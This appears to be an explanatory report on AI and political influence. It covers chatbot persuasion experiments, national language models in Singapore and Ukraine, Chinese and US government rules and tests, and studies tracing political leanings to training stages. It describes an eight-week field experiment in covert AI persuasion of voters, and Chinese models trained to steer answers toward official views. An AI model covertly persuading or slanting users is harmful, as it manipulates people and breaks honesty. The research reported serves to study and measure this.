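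The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Among the chatbots, Claude had the largest effect, at 22.4 points, and Grok the smallest, at 18.8. These figures are not comparable with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, because they measure the change in how many people supported the policy, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people moved on a 100-point scale.

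On a second issue, opposition to a higher minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the advertisement's was 5.9. This comparison is weaker because a technical fault made the advertisement appear as a blank page. Chen and colleagues therefore took the advertisement's figure from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. The unadjusted figure was 9.7, still below the chatbots' effect.

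In November 2025 the researchers ran a second experiment with 6,157 people, this time using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Each model had to argue against the participant's existing view. Claude was again the most persuasive, but this experiment did not include an advertisement.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructing models to argue with facts and evidence made them more persuasive. Chen and colleagues reused the instruction, and in their first experiment it made no overall difference. It made three of the models slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

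*How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports on another experiment, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in which neither tailored messages nor conversations with an AI worked better than a single basic argument. This result is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' findings on personalisation but not with their findings on conversation. A chatbot's advantage over a well-written paragraph may therefore depend on the issue or on how the conversation is set up.

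Chen and colleagues tested no open-weight models, so their benchmark can't show how far a current Qwen or DeepSeek model lags behind the commercial ones. The comparison with advertising also favours the chatbots, because they held participants' attention for longer. A typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot, which takes several minutes to read and answer, while the video took a minute at most. Campaigns can buy a minute of a voter's attention fairly easily, but getting someone who isn't being paid to stay for seven turns of conversation is much harder.

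### From paid participants to voters

In Wisconsin, Defend Our Courts got about 10,000 replies from 1.1 million texts. If Vector Political's estimate also holds there, between 1,000 and 2,000 of the people who replied exchanged ten or more texts. If the chatbot changed the minds of 20% of them, as in the immigration experiment, and 40% of those changes lasted a month, 80 to 160 people would still have been persuaded a month later. This very rough estimate leaves out anyone persuaded by the first text or a shorter exchange. It probably overstates the effect in other ways, since people's views of a candidate may be harder to change than their views on tuition fees, and voters also hear from the other side.

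Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point. They doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with an AI, and they call this a critical bottleneck. Their participants usually carried on after two turns, when they were free to stop, but they had signed up for a survey.

A changed opinion also may not lead to a vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say they think. There is a little evidence from campaigns too. Subtext, a messaging company that sells a campaign chatbot with the AI firm Akillion, says that one client sent nearly 71,000 texts and received 115 donations. But Subtext was promoting its own product, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many of those donors would have given after an ordinary text.

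Chatbots that voters consult themselves may matter more than campaign texts. In polling that Higher Ground Labs describes, 15% of voters said they planned to use an AI chatbot to learn about candidates. These voters ask the questions, so a company or government that had slanted the chatbot would already have their attention.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment on hidden persuasion of this kind. In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 joined a chat platform. During the eight weeks of covert persuasion, participants received $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. The persuasion had little effect on their political views, and 81% answered the final survey.

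These participants were real voters, and they used the platform for much longer than the few minutes of a survey experiment. But they were paid, and fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited had joined. They were also more politically engaged than the average voter, which may have made them harder to persuade. Covert persuasion also differs from open argument, because a model that has to hide its purpose presumably can't spend seven turns presenting facts for one side.

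The result is reassuring about slanted assistants, at least over a couple of months. It doesn't rule out a small effect, which could still matter in a close election if an assistant had tens of millions of users. It also can't show what happens to people who use the same assistant for years, or who live in a country where every available assistant has the same slant.

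## How do governments shape the models their publics use?

Governments have several ways to influence what AI models tell their citizens. Singapore and Ukraine adapt open-weight models to local languages and history, China regulates what public chatbots may say, and the US government sets conditions on the models it buys. These are all declared policies, unlike the CopyCop sites, whose servers Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for.

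### Singapore's SEA-LION

AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore, makes the SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) models. It trained the first version from scratch but has since adapted other developers' models, which is much cheaper. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on another Southeast Asian model, lists Llama, Gemma and Qwen as the base models for versions 3.5 and 4. For version 4, AI Singapore further pretrained a Gemma model on about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages and a Qwen model on about 100 billion tokens in seven.

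According to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore switched base models again for its latest release, starting from two of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, with 30 billion and 120 billion weights. It continued pretraining the smaller model on 150 billion tokens and the larger on 33.5 billion. The data gave most weight to examples in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese. It also included translations between English and regional languages, plus mathematics and code to preserve the models' existing skills.

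Post-training combined supervised fine-tuning with on-policy distillation, in which the model in training writes a response. A much larger "teacher" model, Nvidia's 550-billion-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra, then assigns its own probabilities to the possible tokens at each position, and training moves the smaller model's probabilities towards the teacher's. Afterwards AI Singapore merged the weights of its two models with those of Nvidia's own assistant models. It published four models, a base model and an assistant at each size.

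The hardware and training times in the paper come to about 13,000 hours on H200 chips. That would cost around $70,000 at Runpod's price, not counting staff, data and failed runs, so even a small country could afford this kind of training.

The gains were large in the languages where Nvidia's models had been weakest. On SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own set of tests, the larger model's score rose from 4.98 to 31.35 in Burmese and from 21.83 to 56.35 in Tamil. Burmese is still far below Indonesian, which scores 73.10. AI Singapore attributes this partly to Nvidia's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which handles several regional scripts inefficiently. It breaks Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did.

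An early answer from SEA-LION, a regional model, shows why some people worry about such models. In early 2024 the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported what several models wrote about Suharto, the authoritarian president who ruled Indonesia for three decades. Llama 2 and GPT-4 mentioned his human rights record, while SEA-LION concentrated on his achievements. This is weak evidence of a slant, because it is a single answer from a model that AI Singapore replaced long ago. But a model that learns a country's history mainly from its newspapers could easily miss what those newspapers weren't free to print.

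SEA-HELM doesn't resolve this worry, because a model could score well on it and still praise Suharto. Its eight categories include culture, knowledge and safety, but none is devoted to contested political history. The cultural tests check, for example, whether a model responds appropriately to everyday situations in the Philippines, and the safety test checks whether it recognises culturally inappropriate prompts.

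The way AI Singapore's newest models discuss politics may come more from Nvidia than from Singapore, because AI Singapore trained them to imitate an Nvidia model and then merged them with two other models. Comparing their answers on regional politics with the Nvidia model's would be an easy way to check.

### Ukraine's Siaivo

In June 2025 Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation agreed to build a national language model with Kyivstar, the country's largest telecoms operator. Users of Diia, the government's app for public services, later chose the model's name, Siaivo ("radiance"). Kyivstar builds the model and pays for it, while the ministry coordinates the experts, prepares the data and sets the ethical rules. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua put Kyivstar's initial investment at $1.5–2 million. The company will hand the finished model to the state, according to Digital State's *Ukraine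 Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*.

The partners chose Gemma 3 as the parent model because it already handled Ukrainian well and because of what a ministry official called its "controllability during training" in Odessa Journal's *A Ukrainian LLM will be trained using Google's Gemma model*. They may since have switched to a newer version. In August 2026, the Ukrainian business news site Економічна правда reported in *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво"* that the parent was Gemma 4, while InternetUA, another Ukrainian news site, still reported Gemma 3.

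The developers continue Gemma's pretraining on Ukrainian text and then fine-tune it. They are trying the whole process first on a model with four billion weights, because mistakes on the full-sized model would cost much more. dev.ua's *The Ukrainian language model "Syayvo" has begun to be tested* reported that the small model has been through both stages and a closed test.

Collecting the data is the hardest part. InternetUA reports that the data comes from about 90 state bodies, universities, research institutions and media organisations, and that the state archives alone have supplied over ten terabytes. Some of the material exists only on paper. In November 2026 the team was still recruiting volunteers to check machine-read text against scans of the original documents.

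This may have delayed the project. The ministry first promised a model by December 2025 and then a public test by late spring 2026, according to Економічна правда. It now plans to finish a test version by the end of December 2026 and open it to the public in January 2027. It also plans to publish the base version and the Ukrainian datasets, and to use the model in Diia, in an education app called Mriia and in tools for analysing legislation.

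The project's supporters care about the model's political and historical answers as well as its grammar. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI with Ukrainian DNA*, an expert named Tsvok argues that models should answer such questions "without bias against Ukraine" and leave no doubt about Crimea or the causes of the war in the east. On Crimea this is mostly a demand for accuracy, since international law is clear. But the same training could make a model equally firm about a government decision that Ukrainians disagree on. More than 70 specialists assess the model's language, treatment of culture and history, ethics and technical knowledge. It matters a lot who they are and whether outsiders can see what they changed.

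### Does a Ukrainian model reject Russian propaganda?

Kamińska and Klynina (*Friend or Foe*, 2026) tested whether adapting a model to a country's language also gives it that country's view of the war. They compared Gemma 3 12B with three models made from it: Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian, and Saiga for Russian. INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, built MamayLM and coordinated its release with Ukraine's digital ministry. The comparison did not include Siaivo.

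Kamińska and Klynina chose ten wartime narratives, including the claims that Russians and Ukrainians are one people, that the US organised the Euromaidan protests of 2013–14 as a coup, and that Ukraine's "Nazi regime" requires "denazification". For each narrative, a model had to divide 100% between the well-documented position and the Russian one. They asked the questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian. In each language they used a formal prompt, which asked the model to rank the arguments like a historian, and a short conversational one. This gave 240 results.

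The table shows the average percentage that each model gave to the documented position when the formal prompt was in Russian.

| Model | Adapted for | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Not adapted | 70% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |

Lapa's answers favoured the Russian position on six of the ten narratives. They scored better in the other languages, but with the formal prompt they were still 9.5 points below the four models' average in English and 12 points below in Ukrainian.

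Kamińska and Klynina call this a "Fine-Tuning Paradox", in which the Ukrainian model resists Russian disinformation least and the Russian model resists it most. That overstates the result, because MamayLM, also a Ukrainian model, scored within half a point of Saiga. It is safer to conclude that a model's target language doesn't predict its politics, and three adapted models are too few to support much more. The researchers guess, without having examined the training data, that Lapa's contained little political argument while Saiga's contained more, including material written to counter propaganda.

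The models' answers differed less in their facts than in their assessment of those facts. On "denazification", again in Russian, Lapa gave the documented position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%, although both mentioned Ukraine's democratic record and the far right's poor election results. Saiga labelled the opposing claims propaganda, while Lapa treated them as respectable counterarguments.

Some answers barely changed with adaptation. All four models gave 75% to the documented position on Crimea when the formal prompt was in Russian, and Lapa never fell below 60% on the massacre at Bucha. Kamińska and Klynina think that pretraining data contains so much legal and forensic documentation of these events that fine-tuning doesn't override it. If they are right, this would reassure people worried about national models, but it wouldn't protect answers on subjects with less documentation.

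The percentages are unreliable. In answer to the formal Russian prompt, the original Gemma wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was much stronger, but gave that position only 35%. With the conversational prompt, it gave 75%. MamayLM's lead also disappeared with the conversational prompt in Russian, where it scored slightly below average. As with political questionnaires, the models' free-form answers probably matter more than their forced choices. Siaivo's assessors should still test it in Russian, since a model that is reliable in Ukrainian may not be reliable in Russian.

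### Better service or more control?

One argument for adapting models is that the big developers serve some people badly. A Burmese speaker gets little use from a model that scores 5 out of 100 in Burmese. A commercial developer has little reason to improve it, but a government does, and it also has archives that no company has collected. Adaptation can also correct a slant, because a model that learned about Ukraine mainly from English and Russian text reflects other people's perspectives on the country.

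The case against governments shaping these models is that the same institution chooses the sources, writes the tests and distributes the product. A ministry could produce a one-sided history without censoring anything, by relying on official archives and never testing the model on the people those archives leave out. Pupils who use the model in a school app may not think to look elsewhere.

Both arguments seem right, and which matters more depends largely on whether people can use other models. Singaporeans and Ukrainians can open ChatGPT and compare its answers with those of their national model. Publishing the weights and datasets also helps, because local researchers can look for omissions and train their own versions. A national model would be much more worrying in a country that blocked its competitors.

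### China's rules for public chatbots

China regulates every chatbot that a company offers to the Chinese public, whoever built the model. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. If the service generates illegal content, the provider must stop it, report the problem and correct the model, for example by training it further.

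A technical document from February 2024 turned these duties into tests. Providers must keep at least 500 questions that their model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the ones sampled. They must also keep at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5%. To pass, a model therefore has to give acceptable answers to many questions about China and can't avoid politics altogether.

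The measures don't cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they don't apply to a foreigner who downloads a Chinese model. They can still affect the answers that person gets, because Chinese developers often run their domestic chatbots on the same weights they publish. If a company trains its model to avoid forbidden subjects, the downloaded model will avoid them too, whereas a filter in the company's app affects only people who use the app. Governments may also influence models through state media in the training data, which Fortune reports affects American models as well.

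There is good evidence that some of the behaviour is in the weights. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, describes research called R1dacted, which found censorship in copies of DeepSeek-R1 running on the researchers' own machines. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which is responsible for countering foreign influence, reports that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove "information guidance", meaning answers that steer the reader towards an official view, as opposed to refusals.

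Other evidence suggests that the behaviour can be lost. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A second model, which researchers distilled from the first, answered that evidence shows the state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". These findings don't necessarily conflict, because refusals are easy to notice and train against, as Perplexity did with R1 1776, while a slanted answer on a subject nobody thought to check can remain.

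The effect on readers abroad could be large if the behaviour survives. Chinese models accounted for over half of global token use in February 2026, according to Chinese press figures cited by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. The foundation warns that wider adoption could entrench the Chinese government's narratives internationally.

### How the US government tests Chinese models

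The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, mostly on ability, cost and security. It also measured how often each model repeated inaccurate claims made by the Chinese Communist Party. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. This ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since 4% against 1% would be a much smaller problem than 80% against 20%.

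CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking found the model highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Its censorship rate in Chinese was about the same as that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Moonshot may have concentrated its censorship on the language that Chinese regulators and users care about most. A developer adapting Kimi could test it thoroughly in English, find little censorship, and then use it in a product for Chinese speakers in Malaysia or Canada.

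A government that judges a rival's products has a conflict of interest. When NIST announced the DeepSeek results, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The choice of questions can also favour one country's models. A test of Chinese Communist Party narratives can reveal only a Chinese slant, so American models will nearly always look better on it. A more balanced test would also include subjects on which the US government has a preferred version of events.

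Still, CAISI's findings seem to be more than advertising for American companies. R1dacted and the Swedish agency also found official Chinese influence in open-weight models. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers, including the mild results for Kimi in English. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described that Chinese model as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. The best remedy would be for CAISI to publish enough about its questions and scoring for researchers in other countries to repeat the tests.

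### Neutrality as a condition of sale

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public. It sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy, which the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains in detail:

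- Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality means that a model is nonpartisan and that its developer doesn't intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The word "intentionally" leaves a large gap in this rule. A company wouldn't break it if training data such as Graham and colleagues' economics answers shifted a model's politics by accident. The truthfulness rule might cover some of the resulting answers, but many slanted answers contain no false statements.

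Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. For riskier uses they can request more, including system prompts, bias test results and details of any fine-tuning by a company other than the developer. They can also ask about training done outside the United States and changes made to comply with another country's rules. A vendor that built its product on Qwen might therefore have to explain what Alibaba did to satisfy Chinese regulators, which the vendor may not know.

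Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued that May, shows how one agency applied the order. The department now puts a standard clause in new contracts where AI is a main part of the purchase, and it can end a contract for non-compliance. It suggests testing models with pairs of prompts that differ only in political side. For now it exempts its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories, because it is still working out how the rules apply to research.

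So far the order has mainly produced paperwork. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that it bans no particular model. But the firm considers it the federal government's most significant regulation of AI yet, because such a large buyer can influence how companies develop their products. If a developer offers everyone the same version of a model, a change made to please the government would also reach the public. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and is too lenient on existing contracts.

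The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it. Agencies need not apply its contract requirements to a model they obtain under a free, open-source licence, though they should check the model against the two principles before use. An agency that downloads such a model has no vendor to question or payment to withhold, so it would have to find any slant itself, including any that an unknown developer introduced when modifying the model.

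## When a model leans one way, which stage of training put the lean there?

Pretraining, post-training, and later fine-tuning by someone else can each give a model a political lean. If the versions from before and after a stage are public, anyone can test whether the lean appeared during that stage. Working out how much each stage contributed is harder, because the effect of one stage often depends on the others.

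People who ask whose disposition a model is showing may mean any of three things:

- Which stage of training caused it?
- Who chose the data for that stage?
- Who should answer for it?

Suppose a model praises China's courts because its developer pretrained it on web pages that included a lot of Chinese state news. The developer chose the pages, probably without reading them, and government officials wrote some of the text. These facts alone don't settle who should answer for the praise, because that also depends on the law and on what the developer and the officials could have known.

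### Chinese state news in pretraining data

The best evidence that pretraining can make a model lean one way comes from six linked studies that *Nature* published in 2026. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments influence AI models by controlling their own press, because developers train on whatever text is freely available online.

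One of the studies covered 37 countries. In each, at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live in that country, so text in the language mostly reflects one country's media. The researchers asked two GPT models and two Claude models about 134 questions per country on its government, institutions and leaders, once in English and once in the national language. An AI judge picked the more favourable answer of each pair. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the judge picked the answer in the national language. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the companies had essentially retired these models by the time it appeared, but that the researchers found the same pattern in GPT-5.5.

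This is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. Waight and colleagues therefore looked for a mechanism in China, where they could identify the state's text. They took newspaper articles that followed government scripts and text from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas, then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, an open training dataset made from web crawls. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

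Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer that excluded official websites would still pick up most of this text.

Outsiders don't know what OpenAI and Anthropic train on, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorised state media. They gave the models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from it. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

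### Training Llama on scripted news

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, whose training data had included very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles of similar topic and date from state-controlled newspapers, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They trained each version on 64,000 examples and saved a copy after every 6,400. They then gave each copy, and the original model, the same short fine-tuning in English so that the models could answer questions.

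GPT-4o compared each retrained copy's answers with the original model's on 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese. If the extra training had made no difference, each copy would have given the more favourable answer about half the time. The copy trained on scripted news gave it almost 80% of the time after only 6,400 examples. The other two kinds of text also made the model more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the final version trained on web pages both answered yes, while the final version trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country.

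The researchers caution that text used late in training probably influences a model more than text used earlier. Llama's training ended with the state news, whereas ordinary pretraining would scatter this text among trillions of tokens. The experiment therefore shows that state news can shift a model's answers, but not how much it has shifted ChatGPT's.

This experiment is more direct evidence of what someone modifying a model could do. The researchers used LoRA and cut each example to at most 512 tokens, so 6,400 examples contain no more than 3.3 million tokens. Anyone with a few dollars to spend on computing could do the same to a downloaded model. The researchers also got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B.

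### Base models and their chat versions

Bladon and Bent (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They compared the base and chat versions of seven open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from three Western and four Chinese developers. They wrote short disputes between two unnamed countries, such as one in which one country's military aircraft enters the other's airspace and the other shoots it down. They then filled in names from a list of eight countries, which make 28 possible pairs, and asked the models in English, French and Chinese which country had acted more justifiably.

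The model had to answer A or B. The researchers didn't wait for it to write anything, but read off the probabilities it gave to the two letters:

favourability to China = log P(China's letter) − log P(other country's letter)

They swapped the order of the countries and the roles of aggressor and defender, and asked which country had acted less justifiably. For their main results, they kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the two questions usually produced opposite answers, as they should if a model has a real preference. A score of zero means the model favours neither side. The table gives the English scores for the Chinese developers' models.

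| Model | Base version | Chat version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a score converts it to odds. Qwen's chat version gives e^2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour, while its base version gives e^−0.15, or 0.86 to 1, close to even. Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift in odds, but 18 to 1 is the chat version's odds. The shift from the base version is e^3.06, or about 21-fold.

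The three Western developers' models all moved away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04, and three of the four Chinese developers' models moved towards it. Six of the seven models therefore shifted towards their developer's own region. This is suggestive, but if each direction were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen one time in eight. A test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032), though it is still based on seven models. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China.

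Qwen's lean also looks weaker in other tests. When Bladon and Bent let it write a sentence or two of reasoning before it chose, it picked China about half the time, largely because it tended to choose option B whichever country that was. The underlying probabilities still favoured China, but by about 2 to 1 instead of 18 to 1. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, asked the much larger Qwen2.5 72B to judge American and Chinese accounts of historical events, and allowed it to answer that both were equally correct. It gave that answer 38% of the time, chose the American account 31% of the time and the Chinese one 21%. A person chatting with Qwen might notice much less of a lean than the forced choice implies.

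### What can a base model's forced choice show?

Qwen's base version put more than 99% of its probability on A or B, so it had no trouble with the format. Its near-even split between them could have several explanations. The model may not favour either country, or it may have a leaning that this question doesn't reveal. It could also be predicting the answers of many writers, with those of Chinese and American columnists roughly cancelling out, since a bare multiple-choice question contains little information about who is answering.

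The comparison shows that Alibaba's base model doesn't favour China by default on this test and that its chat model does. It doesn't rule out a contribution from pretraining, and Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have leanings their test misses. An outsider could check by giving Qwen's base version a short, politically neutral fine-tuning, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama, and then repeating the test. If a strong lean towards China appeared, Alibaba's own post-training would be unlikely to be its only source.

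Even the basic comparison is unreliable for two of the base models. Mistral's put only 0.04% of its probability on A or B, so its choice between them means very little. GLM's behaved so differently from the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been trained on instructions, in which case it isn't a true base model.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two papers' main claims conflict, but their results can both be right. Waight and colleagues mostly compared one model's answers in two languages, on questions about real leaders and institutions. Bladon and Bent compared two versions of a model, on invented disputes where either country could play either part. Bladon and Bent's design leaves out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen, where Chinese developers probably have the most reason to intervene. Their main results are in English, where Waight and colleagues found that state news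 had less effect.

Bladon and Bent's own figures show a possible effect of pretraining. All seven base models became more favourable to China when the scenario was in Chinese, by 0.06 to 0.81. Most of these shifts are small, and the two largest are from the unreliable Mistral and GLM bases. The Chinese translations may also have contributed, because Claude wrote them in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

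Waight and colleagues can't rule out that post-training caused some of the difference they saw between Chinese and English in commercial models, since OpenAI and Anthropic presumably post-train in both languages. They also found that DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their prompts, in English as well as Chinese. Such a consistent gap is hard to explain by Chinese web pages alone, since DeepSeek and OpenAI probably both use plenty of them. DeepSeek's own choices seem a likelier cause.

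A lean can also come from the two stages combined. Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones and found that Qwen's chat version most favoured "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and least favoured "Bretherland", which sounds English. Qwen presumably learned what Chinese names sound like in pretraining. If post-training then taught it to favour China, its preference for Zhaodong depended on both stages.

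Neither study shows that anyone intended these results. Good Authority reports no evidence that governments tried to influence models in the past. Bladon and Bent can't tell whether Alibaba wanted Qwen to favour China or caused the lean by accident while training for something else. Such accidents can happen when a slant on one subject spreads to others.

### Following Olmo through each stage

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used other models to classify samples of Olmo 3's public training data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining data and by 6.3 to 1 in the examples for supervised fine-tuning. They then tested public checkpoints of the seven-billion-weight model on eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration. The base version already leaned in the same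 directions as the later ones, so pretraining seems to have set the direction of Olmo's political leanings.

Olmo's positions on the eight issues also correlated with those in its training data, at 0.91 to 0.96. This doesn't prove that the positions came from that data, and Ceron and colleagues make no causal claim. The pretraining datasets of three unrelated models correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so Olmo's answers would probably match data it was never trained on almost as well.

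Other dispositions arrive later. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options through the training of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3.1 Instruct. The preference barely changed during supervised fine-tuning, then jumped during preference training. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 also went through preference training but never acquired this preference. Its preference pairs compared strong reasoning with weak reasoning, whereas Instruct's compared chat answers. Knowing which stage caused a disposition therefore isn't enough, because the same stage can have very different effects with different data.

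The training method also affects a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) trained models on identical preference data with different algorithms and got models that expressed different values. The people who chose the algorithm may therefore have shaped a model's values along with those who chose the data.

### A developer, a second firm and a campaign

Suppose a developer publishes a base model, a second firm turns it into an assistant, and a campaign fine-tunes the assistant on its candidate's speeches about tax. The campaign's model turns out to argue against environmental regulation, which the speeches never mention. A researcher asks every version the same questions about the environment and scores the answers from −100 (always for stricter rules) to +100 (always against). These scores are invented:

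| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Developer's base model | −5 |
| Firm's assistant | −20 |
| Campaign's model | +10 |
| Base model fine-tuned directly on the campaign's speeches | +5 |

The firm's training lowered the score by 15, and the campaign's raised it by 30. If the campaign just wants to know whether its own fine-tuning caused the problem, it only needs to compare its model with the assistant.

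The last row of the table is a model that the researcher has to train specially. The same speeches move the base model by only 10 points, so the other 20 depend on the firm's training as well:

interaction = (10 − (−20)) − (5 − (−5)) = 20

Perhaps the assistant has a settled persona that extends the change on tax to the environment, while the base model has none. The researcher could split the 20 points equally between the campaign and the firm, but this would only be a convention, since neither would have produced them alone.

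In real models too, a later and apparently unrelated choice can change how much earlier training matters. When Waight and colleagues translated their fine-tuning examples into Chinese, earlier training on the same scripted state news had less effect on the model's answers.

The developer's contribution is the hardest to isolate, because nobody can remove pretraining and test what is left. Researchers can only put a different base model through the same two later stages and see whether it ends up with a different lean. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a similar method, cross-tuning, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two base models on two sets of instruction data, in all four combinations, and repeated each three times with different random settings to measure the effect of chance. They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring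 a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

Political opinions may not follow that pattern. Few people write instruction data to change how a model reacts to survival rates, but a campaign would choose its examples to change the model's politics. The design would still work for the campaign's model if the researcher could get the data.

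### When a version is missing

If the firm never publishes its assistant, the researcher has only the base model at −5 and the campaign's model at +10. The 15-point difference would be the same whether the firm moved the model left and the campaign then moved it a long way right, or the firm caused the whole shift. The firm and the campaign could blame each other, and no outside test of the two public models would show how much each had contributed.

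A missing base model, as with Qwen 3 32B, causes the same problem one step earlier. Even with every version published, a researcher would need the training data to make new combinations and measure interactions. The researcher must also know which models to compare, which may first require testing the campaign model's ancestry.

Three companies in turn trained the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776, and each company's version is public. Rager and colleagues tested all three. DeepSeek's version refused to discuss topics that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, and its refusals differed substantially from those of Meta's Llama 3.3. This suggests that DeepSeek's fine-tuning introduced the political refusals.

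However, that fine-tuning used answers from the full-sized R1, so the cause goes back to R1's own training. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to that training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. V3 censored only about 13% of them, so R1's later training may have added most of the censorship. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because *R1dacted* chose the prompts on the basis that R1 censored them, and almost any other model would have censored fewer of them.

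### Does a fine-tuned model have values of its own?

One view is that a model anyone can retrain has no values of its own, only the perspective it was last given. A good deal of evidence supports this. Salnikov and colleagues found that four models chose China's account of its disputes with the United States between 14% and 24% of the time. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four chose it at least 92% of the time. Fine-tuning can change a model almost as quickly. Training on 50 examples of workplace advice was enough to shift GPT-4.1's politics on unrelated subjects.

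But the effects of earlier training often persist. When Bladon and Bent instructed Qwen's chat version to be as neutral as possible, its score on the main question fell from 3.09 to 1.37, which still means odds of about 4 to 1 in China's favour. GPT-4.1 stayed left of centre after training on right-leaning economics. The most recent instructions or training examples also can't explain the refusals that came back in the quantised R1 1776, because quantising adds neither.

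A model keeps traces of every frame it has had. The latest frame usually dominates on the subjects its training covered, but older ones can still affect other subjects or return when something disturbs the weights. How long older frames last probably varies by subject. For example, the Ukrainian and Russian versions of Gemma still matched the original on Crimea in the formal Russian test but differed widely on other wartime claims.

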